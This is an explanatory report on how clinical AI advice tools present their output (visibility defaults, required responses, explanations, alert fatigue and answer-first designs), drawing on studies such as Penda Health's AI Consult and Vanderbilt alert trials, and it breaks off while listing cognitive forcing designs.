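# Interface choices for clinical AI advice: default visibility, required responses, uncertainty and alternatives

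## Clinical AI advice and the ways it is misused

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse information about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as a warning when two drugs interact. Many newer ones use machine learning. Developers train a model on past images, records or text, and the model then suggests a diagnosis, risk score or treatment for the current patient. This output is the tool's advice. Most tools can also show an explanation, which here means anything on the screen meant to justify the advice. The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it, so the tool affects the patient only through how the clinician responds to what it displays. The same model can therefore lead to different decisions in two hospitals that display its output differently.

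### Kinds of tool and explanation

Research on these systems covers four main kinds of tool:

- An image reader classifies a scan or photograph, for example a skin lesion as benign or malignant.
- A risk alert calculates the chance of a coming event from the patient's record, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and notifies staff when the chance is high.
- A treatment recommender proposes an action, such as a drug dose for the next hour.
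- A language-model consultant, such as ChatGPT, answers in free text; in a 2026 simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, one produced suggestions while physicians were still gathering information from the patient.

Explanations vary more. A feature-importance list ranks the inputs that contributed most to the advice. SHAP and LIME are two common ways to compute one. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to give each input its share of the prediction, and LIME fits a simpler model around the single case. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the advice. A similar-cases display shows earlier patients who resemble the current one, or the training examples that most influenced the model. Some treatment recommenders show how the predicted risk of death changes with the dose, or how much better the recommended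 action scores than the alternatives. Language models add written reasoning, which *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) treats as one of their main strengths, because a physician can read and check it.

Clinicians sometimes find these displays hard to read. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 interview and focus-group studies with hospital staff. Staff had trouble interpreting SHAP plots and preferred short, high-level information with simple graphics.

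### One patient, four choices

Take an invented patient. A 62-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. His electrocardiogram looks slightly abnormal and a blood test suggests damage to the heart muscle. The hospital's tool puts forward a heart attack. In fact he has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, and the blood thinners that doctors give for a heart attack could kill him. The model and its mistake stay the same from here on, while four design choices change what the doctor sees:

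- Default visibility settles whether "heart attack" is already there when the doctor opens the record or waits behind a button. The explanation has a setting of its own. A list of influential features (age, blood test, electrocardiogram) can sit under the diagnosis or open only on a click.
- The response requirement settles what the doctor must do before going on. That may be nothing, or the doctor may have to accept or reject the diagnosis and give a reason. A stricter design asks for the doctor's own diagnosis first. The strictest is a hard stop, which here would block the order for blood thinners until the doctor had answered a question about the back pain.
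- The uncertainty display may be absent, or it may read "80%", or it may warn that the tool errs more often when pain spreads to the back. (Whether 80% really means 80% is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency.)
- The alternative display settles whether "heart attack" stands alone or heads a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, with aortic dissection somewhere below it.

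The simplest interface immediately shows a single diagnosis, with no uncertainty estimate, alternatives or required response, and a tired doctor can go from reading it to ordering blood thinners in seconds. Interfaces that add these features take more time for every patient, including the many for whom the tool is right. They can also cause alert fatigue, in which people start dismissing interruptions unread after too many unhelpful ones.

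Harm of this kind has also happened in real cases. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and anticoagulants in 10%.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

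Clinicians can misuse AI advice by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance, also called automation bias) or by rejecting or ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) quantified all four combinations in a simulated intensive care experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight physicians examined a mannequin with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written to be safe, dangerously high or dangerously low, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically.

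| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance (71% of 152 safe recommendations) | Under-reliance (29%) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (17% of 76 unsafe recommendations) | Appropriate rejection (83%) |

The physicians caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations if requests for a senior opinion also count as catches. But the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians were not under time pressure, so subtler errors would probably get through more often on a busy ward. The 29% may not all be mistakes, because experts disagree on the best doses in sepsis, and a physician who stopped a "safe" dose may have had a defensible preference for another.

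The table also doesn't show whether the tool changed the doctor's mind. If a doctor already thought the patient was having a heart attack before seeing the advice, agreement with the tool does not show that it influenced the diagnosis. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a person first answers correctly, then changes their answer to match wrong advice.

The data in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) show how much the choice of measure matters, because a vendor or a critic could quote either of two very different error rates. In the study, 223 dermatologists each judged 24 skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from an AI image reader that was right on 19 of them. After wrong advice, the final answer was wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%),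 but in most of those the dermatologist's first answer had also been wrong. In the 569 cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer 82 times (14%).

Under-reliance was the larger problem in that study. The tool gave correct advice in 1,384 cases where the dermatologist's first answer was wrong, and the dermatologists corrected themselves in only 139 of them, about 10%. These cases include undecided first answers, which were counted as wrong. Overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, whereas following the tool every time would have produced 79%.

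*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians who had only conventional resources. Physicians may have relied too little on the model's advice, or they may have prompted it poorly.

### Weight of advice

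Following and not following are too coarse when the answer is a probability or a dose, since a clinician can move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor in the example puts the chance of a heart attack at 40%, sees the tool's 80% and settles on 70%. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the doctor has moved three quarters of the way to the tool's estimate. A value of 0 means the doctor's estimate did not change, 1 means full adoption, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from the advice. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to leave the case out.

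Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, used the measure with 283 palliative-care clinicians, who estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half from a colleague in another profession. The average weight given to the advice was 0.44 in the algorithm group and 0.31 in the colleague group. The algorithm label increased the weight even though the researchers had told that group the tool was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

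Weight of advice measures how far clinicians move toward the advice, not whether they were right to do so. A weight of 0.75 is disastrous for the man with the torn aorta, though it would be good practice for a man with a heart attack. In the intensive-care simulation, Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight between safe and unsafe recommendations, although physicians stopped the unsafe ones almost three times as often. Readers can therefore learn little from a high average weight in a sales document unless the vendor reports correct and incorrect advice separately.

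### A trial with planted errors

One would expect physicians to resist bad AI advice if they have been trained in how AI fails and are free to ignore it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested such a group in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

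Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual diagnostic resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to a set with errors inserted in three of the six. According to the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should be able to identify them. NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

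For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Three reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with clean recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

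These averages probably understate the harm from flawed advice, because they cover all six vignettes and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three, even though some of its physicians never looked at the advice.

The scoring has the opposite effect, because the entry that MedPath reproduces gives 18 points for the best leading diagnosis and one point for most other items, so getting that diagnosis wrong sharply lowers the total score. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan filed that April, had given the leading diagnosis only 2 points. The separate result for the leading diagnosis does not depend on the weighting and is in the same direction.

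A buyer should notice two other features of the design. There was no group without AI, so the trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, and leaves open whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better with no tool at all. And half the cases in the flawed group contained an error, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working product. Rare errors could be easier to live with or harder to spot, and this experiment cannot settle which. (Qazi's group went on to test warning signals as a remedy in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

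The effect extends beyond language models and novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

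### Explanations that nobody uses

The usual response to over-reliance is to show clinicians why the tool gave its advice. This is meant to help a doctor who sees "age, blood test, electrocardiogram" notice that the list omits the patient's back pain, and reconsider. It works only if the doctor reads the list, compares it with the patient and acts on the mismatch, and displaying an explanation does not ensure any of these steps.

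*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 physicians in an intensive-care simulation, where four explanations appeared beside each AI recommendation. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a sample of this size to confirm or rule out. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of a case, so physicians who read them may have found little to reveal the error. Physicians' ratings of each explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, which is a problem for anyone who evaluates these tools by questionnaire.

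A different sort of explanation, which told participants what to check in the image, did better. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave 56 medical students and doctors chest X-rays to check for fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong on 6 of 24 images. Half of the participants could press a button to open a short card that named the region to inspect and the signs to look for there, with no heatmap, confidence score or further verdict. When the advice was wrong, participants with the button looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer looking at the X-ray. Whether clinicians use an explanation thus seems to depend on what it gives them to check, and perhaps also on when and how they receive it.

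## Deciding what appears without being asked for

Participants in the chest X-ray experiment had to press a button to open the explanation card, while the intensive-care physicians were shown four explanations automatically. Every element of an advisory tool needs a setting for whether it appears automatically or only on request. For the advice itself, that setting determines whether some clinicians see it at all.

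From quietest to loudest, the usual levels are:

- Hidden until requested: nothing appears until the clinician clicks a button or types a question.
- A passive mark: an icon, a coloured dot or a line in a side panel signals that there is advice, and the clinician opens it or doesn't.
- Shown in full: the advice sits on the screen beside the patient's data, and the clinician can carry on working without touching it.
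- An interrupting pop-up: a window covers the record, and the clinician has to deal with it before going on, if only by closing it.

A pop-up therefore comes with a small response requirement built in. Anything stricter, such as a demand for a reason, is a further choice.

It makes sense to set the default visibility of the advice and its explanation separately, because showing or hiding each has different drawbacks. Doctors who don't open hidden advice get no help from it, but a doctor who already agrees with the advice for good reasons loses little if the explanation is hidden. An explanation that is always shown adds reading for every patient and can make wrong advice more convincing.

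### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built two versions of a language-model tool called AI Consult, with opposite defaults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat everything from infant fevers to chronic disease.

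Version 1, from February 2024, gave advice only on request. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose what to get feedback on, and read the model's answer. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, gave 85 of the responses one of the top two marks on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors noted many cases where a clinician had not acted on correct, usable feedback. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the low uptake to clinicians having to ask for help, which interrupted the flow of the visit. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the later study and helped to analyse it.

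Sixty per cent of visits is a reasonable rate of use for a voluntary tool. The problem is probably which visits make up the other 40%, because a clinician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

Version 2, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green is shown as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, is a ringing bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. In one example from OpenAI, a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed anaemia. The response flagged the unaddressed anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. The reasoning arrives with the recommendation, so advice and explanation share one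 setting.

#### Triggers

Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient was about to move to another room, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to take that back. In the final version, the record system sends the notes written so far to the model whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields: chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications.

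Advice also has to arrive in time to be useful. After launch, simultaneous requests from many clinicians slowed responses so much that they came too late, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians habitually wrote up the visit after the patient had left to collect medicines, which was too late for any trigger to help, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

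Testing also exposed a loop in which acknowledging one alert could produce another. If a clinician acknowledged a red alert about an earlier step while still writing the clinical notes, the software counted the click as a trigger and sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model could then return another red alert because the notes were incomplete, and acknowledging that alert started the cycle again. Engineers fixed the problem by excluding acknowledgements from the list of triggers. A buyer can check a similar product for this fault in a few minutes by acknowledging an alert in mid-sentence and waiting.

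#### Thresholds

AI Consult's model sets the colour of each response by following instructions that define each colour and give worked examples, not by applying a numerical cutoff. Penda wrote the examples so that missing vital signs would turn the response red, because clinicians can't sensibly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. At first, missing details in the patient's history also turned it red. Those alerts were reasonable, but to act on all of them, Penda's staff would have had to change drastically how they take notes, so the team relaxed the threshold. Later feedback from clinicians led Penda to remove requests for tests that its clinics don't have. OpenAI adds that the feedback also led Penda to remove alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure.

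The first build had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell because many worthwhile corrections did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming.

Korom and colleagues later checked the colours against the judgement of independent physicians, who rated the records of finished visits. This table gives the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error, by the last colour in that category:

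| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours ranked visits roughly correctly by how often they contained errors in diagnosis and treatment, but were uninformative about errors in the choice of tests. More than half of the visits that ended with a yellow treatment response contained a treatment error, yet yellow responses appeared only as a bell that the clinician was free never to open. Even among visits that ended with a green tick, a third contained a treatment error. These percentages are rough because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately on what counts as an error. Penda could lower the threshold and turn some of the bells into pop-ups, but this would interrupt more visits where nothing is wrong.

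### Why the Penda study cannot isolate visibility

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the figures for its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), or about one fewer for every 18 visits. They also made 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

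Clinicians with the tool spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that Penda was running a randomised trial with the health organisation PATH to measure effects on patients.

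The study doesn't show whether the switch from a button to automatic display caused the fall in errors, because the comparison group had no tool rather than version 1. Version 2 also differed from version 1 in covering every visit, sorting its feedback by severity and making clinicians acknowledge the worst alerts.

During February, the induction month, clinicians had initial training but no follow-up coaching. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response in any category was still red, indicating an uncorrected problem. It also ran the software silently for clinicians without access so it could calculate the same rate for them. At the start, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those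 who could not.

From March, Penda appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, offered individual coaching and showed clinicians how their rates ranked against their peers'. By then, engineers had also made the tool faster and more reliable. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The data don't show how much of the drop came from the coaching and how much from the technical fixes, but a clinic that buys the same traffic-light tool without either should probably expect results closer to February's.

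### A trial that varied only visibility

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, because the model, threshold and alert content were the same for both displays it tested. In neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a statistical model calculated at check-in a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. Whenever the risk reached 2%, the record system randomly assigned the visit to one of the two displays. In 307 visits, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and hovering over them opened the full alert. In 289 visits, the same words appeared and the alert also popped up by itself.

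Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive mark.

The gap is so large that no plausible flaw would eliminate it, though 42% probably overstates how often the pop-up led to an assessment. The trial recorded the choice through the tool, so a doctor who asked about suicide without touching the passive mark did not count. Some who clicked "assess" after a pop-up may just have wanted to clear the window, since only 63 of those 121 visits had an assessment in the notes. Going by the notes, the rates were 22% with the pop-up and 4% with the passive mark. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no tool, clinicians had documented an assessment for about 8% of patients at similar predicted risk, so the passive mark may have achieved nothing. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt in the following 30 days,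 so the trial has not yet shown that the change in clinicians' behavior affected patient outcomes.

Unobtrusive cues may do badly because clinicians don't notice them. In a usability test reported in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019), 12 hospital clinicians tried two versions of a reminder to prescribe a heart-failure drug, a pop-up and a sidebar link. Seven did not quickly notice the link and needed the researchers to point it out, including one who said, "I never would have noticed it in the first place."

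Whether participants preferred the sidebar or the pop-up depended partly on their job. A second-year resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the sidebar. A first-year resident, busy entering orders, thought the pop-up would be useful. Surgical and covering staff wanted to dismiss the reminder for themselves while leaving it in place for the team responsible for the patient's heart. Some participants proposed keeping the link in the sidebar and showing a pop-up only if nobody had reviewed it by the end of the day. That is a sensible default for advice that can wait several hours, but it would be useless for an emergency such as a torn aorta.

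### Whether the explanation should appear too

More prominent settings clearly draw more attention to the advice, but the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood", according to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied sonographers.

In the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, the extra attention physicians gave when advice was unsafe went almost entirely to the advice itself. This may undermine the argument for always showing an explanation, which assumes that physicians will look at the explanation when the advice is unsafe.

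Other measurements from the same experiment suggest that attention is not a reliable sign of usefulness. The physicians rated the display of influential training cases 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, well below the average for explanations. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any other explanation, about six times as much as chance would predict, compared with about three times for the list of important features. It also had more text than the list, so the extra looking may have been reading time. The physicians blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, which suggests that the physicians were not giving the AI display their full attention. However, all four explanations were shown at once on a 60-inch television, and a single explanation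 on an ordinary monitor might fare better.

Even a physician who reads the explanation may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, likewise found that healthcare workers gave more weight to explained advice.

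The size of this effect can be considerable. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* is a 2025 experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions on written cases before and after seeing a tool's advice. All had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot of how much each input contributed, and the result with the plot and a written clinical interpretation. The average weight of advice was as follows in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025):

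| Seniority | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior physicians) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (training in a subspecialty) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (training in a specialty) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Senior physicians gave the least weight to advice without explanations, and explanations increased that weight the most. With the full package, they followed the tool as closely as residents did. Among fellows, who already gave unexplained advice a good deal of weight, the differences could be due to chance. The effect also varied by department, with the weight given to advice rising from 0.43 to 0.83 among emergency doctors but only from 0.48 to 0.58 among surgical staff.

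These numbers are evidence that adding a plain-language interpretation gets advice accepted more often. The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, all of which can rise even when the advice is wrong. The written interpretation always appeared with the SHAP plot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the text would work as well alone.

### Showing detail in steps

A designer can also let clinicians explore the model's reasoning, which might encourage scrutiny. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested this with 17 clinicians (six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four others). Each clinician assessed the sepsis risk of three patients using a fixed explanation, which summarized the important features and interpreted them in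 words, and three using an interactive one that let them query the model in several ways. One of the model's predictions in each set of three was wrong.

The fixed explanation was easier, quicker and less tiring to use than the interactive one. Average accuracy after seeing the advice was almost the same, 72.5% with the fixed explanation and 74.5% with the interactive one, with an uncertainty of more than 15 percentage points either way. When the advice was wrong, however, participants resisted it 65% of the time with the fixed explanation and 47% with the interactive one.

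The whole difference came from people with less intensive-care experience. Experienced participants resisted wrong advice 86% of the time under both designs. Among the less experienced, the rate fell from 50% with the fixed explanation to 20% with the interactive one. With 17 participants, that drop appears to be from five people to two, so it is only a warning. People also became more confident after seeing the advice in the interactive version, without a matching rise in accuracy. One possible reason is that exploring the explanation takes effort, and people without the background to spot a flaw may mistake that effort for checking the advice.

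Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend showing detail in steps, an idea their participants also suggested independently. A short, fixed explanation appears by default, and the interactive features open on request. This fits the preference for brief, high-level information that hospital staff expressed in the interview studies. The experiment compared a fixed design with an interactive one, but did not test a stepped version.

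It is hard to say whether clinicians would open the later steps, because none of the studies cited here has usage logs from live care showing how often clinicians open optional explanations. The nearest figures from live care are for the advice itself. Clinicians requested AI Consult's feedback in about 60% of visits when it was behind a button, and acted on Vanderbilt's passive mark in 4%. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 12.5% of AI Consult's 155,450 responses, but do not say in their main text how often anyone opened a yellow bell.

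Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, used screen recordings to analyse how 12 clinicians explored optional detail in AICare, a tool that charts a patient's predicted risk over time and lets the user inspect the factors behind it. The nine senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, and the three juniors 0.6 times. Seniors also paged through the list of risk factors about twice as often as juniors. The sessions took place in a quiet office with a researcher next to the clinician, so clinicians on a busy ward would probably use these features less.

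If that pattern holds, the clinicians most likely to need the deeper layers are the least likely to open them, so the first layer has to contain whatever would expose a mistake. For the man with the torn aorta, a line saying that the model had no information about his back pain should appear next to "heart attack", while the ranked list of features can be shown after a click. But adding information to the first layer risks clutter. Several of AICare's users found the risk chart messy or overwhelming when it showed multiple indicators at once, and one nurse suggested making the main curve more prominent.

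Putting an explanation behind a click can also serve as cognitive forcing, if the aim is to make clinicians think before they read it.

### Alert fatigue

Even if pop-ups get ten times the response of a passive mark, staff may dismiss most of them when they are used for everything. Hospitals have already tried something close to this with rule-based alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,991,823 alerts that Vanderbilt's record system generated in 2019 and 2020. Staff accepted 12.3% of them and overrode, cancelled or merely acknowledged the rest. The most frequent alert, a reminder that a newly admitted patient's list of home medicines was incomplete, fired 625,525 times, about a fifth of the total, and staff accepted it 2% of the time.

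Alert fatigue builds up from this kind of experience and carries over to other alerts. Even an accurate pop-up from a new AI tool reaches someone who has learned that seven out of eight alerts need no action. These figures come from one US centre and predate language-model tools, but a buyer can ask their own hospital for the same numbers before adding another source of interruptions.

Many useless alerts come from rules that don't account for the setting. One Vanderbilt alert warned against giving certain painkillers in pregnancy but also fired on the postpartum ward, where patients had already given birth. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict which alerts staff would reject and turned the patterns into suggested exclusions. Ninety-six of the suggestions proved helpful, and together they would have removed 9.3% of all alerts. For an alert about patients who had not been marked as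 in bed, the exclusions would have cut the volume by a third and raised acceptance from 25% to 38%.

But low acceptance does not prove that an alert is useless. For one psychiatric consultation department, the same method generated a suggestion to silence a critical alert about patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who reviewed the suggestion rejected it and saw the low acceptance as a reason to retrain staff.

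Better models will produce fewer false alarms, but most warnings about rare events will still be false alarms even when the model is well calibrated. In the trial by Walsh and colleagues, the average predicted risk among flagged patients was a little over 3%. If that estimate is accurate, about 29 out of 30 flagged patients would not have attempted suicide in the next month. The pop-up was tolerable partly because only 8% of visits crossed the threshold and because the recommended response was a conversation. The same proportion of false alarms would be much harder to justify for an alert that delayed a drug order.

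### How a wrong setting shows up in use

When software shows too little by default, clinicians can miss correct warnings. During the first weeks at Penda, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and reassessment of the child's breathing, and the child died. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet display reliably and the software was not yet recording acknowledgements. In the group without access, where the software ran without showing clinicians its output, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after it had flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination.

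A vendor's accuracy figures don't reveal such failures, because the model was right. A hospital can find them by comparing the warnings the software generated with those clinicians opened. If the log records only the final decision, an unseen warning looks the same as one the clinician considered and rejected. Another check is to run the software silently for some staff, as Penda did. If staff with the alerts correct no more problems than staff without them, the display is not working.

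The harm from a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is harder to detect because most of the usual measures, including satisfaction, confidence and acceptance, improve. Average accuracy may also rise, since the tool is usually right, and in the sepsis experiment the average concealed the poor performance of less experienced staff. According to the trade publication DHInsights, an experiment on skin lesions also found authoritative-sounding AI information strikingly persuasive. To see the harm, a hospital has to analyse the cases where the advice was wrong separately, with separate results for junior and senior staff. In live use, such cases may be too few or discovered too late, so the display is worth testing beforehand on cases with known errors.

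Alerts that people dismiss unread are the easiest to find. Acceptance is low and barely changes with the alert's content, and a few people often account for many of the dismissals. At Penda, most clinicians left fewer problems in red as the coaching went on, but the tenth with the worst rates slipped back toward the end. One doctor in the usability test by Blecker and colleagues described the habit: "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss." Most systems could log how long each alert is open before it is dismissed, which would identify clinicians who close a 60-word warning in under a second, too quickly to have read it.

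## Asking for the clinician's judgement before the advice

A tool can also hold its advice back until the clinician has given an answer of their own. The procedure has three steps:

1. The clinician looks at the patient's data and records an answer, such as a diagnosis, a dose or a probability.
2. The tool displays its advice, with or without an explanation.
3. The clinician confirms the first answer or changes it.

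Researchers often measure reliance on advice by asking for the clinician's judgement first, as in the study of dermatologists with an image reader. In a working product, the purpose is instead to have the doctor think about the patient before seeing a suggested diagnosis such as "heart attack".

### Anchoring

The argument for asking clinicians for their judgement first is based on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first estimate or idea, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. For example, a patient's pain may spread to the back while the electrocardiogram and blood test both fit a heart attack. A doctor who reads "heart attack" before looking at the record starts from that diagnosis and may look no further. A doctor who has to write a diagnosis first is more likely to wonder about the pain spreading to the back, and to notice the disagreement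 when the tool suggests a heart attack.

But the doctor's first answer is also an anchor. A doctor who has written "heart attack" has a position to defend when the tool correctly suggests a torn aorta. So asking first should weaken the influence of all advice, including correct advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured the pull of early advice on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. A red triangle appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at 60% or more, which let the researchers compare findings just above and just below that line:

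| AI's rating of the finding | Marked present, AI shown at once | Marked present, own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

The rise was 15 percentage points among radiologists who answered first and 28 in the other group. Those who answered first rarely changed their answers afterwards, so their 15 points mostly reflect real differences between the X-rays. The 13-point gap between the groups is a fair estimate of the triangle's effect. In a later breakdown, most of this effect came from findings that needed no urgent care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%).

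### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI advice

Asking for an answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, an idea clinicians had before they had AI advice. Pat Croskerry wrote in 2003 about cognitive forcing strategies for clinicians, such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative explicitly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general view of its competence instead of evaluating each explanation on its merits, and that an explanation mostly makes the AI seem more competent.

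Buçinca and her co-authors tried three ways of interrupting this habit:

- Explanation on demand: the advice and its explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- Own answer first: the participant answered, then saw the advice and explanation and could change the answer.
- Enforced wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice and explanation appeared.

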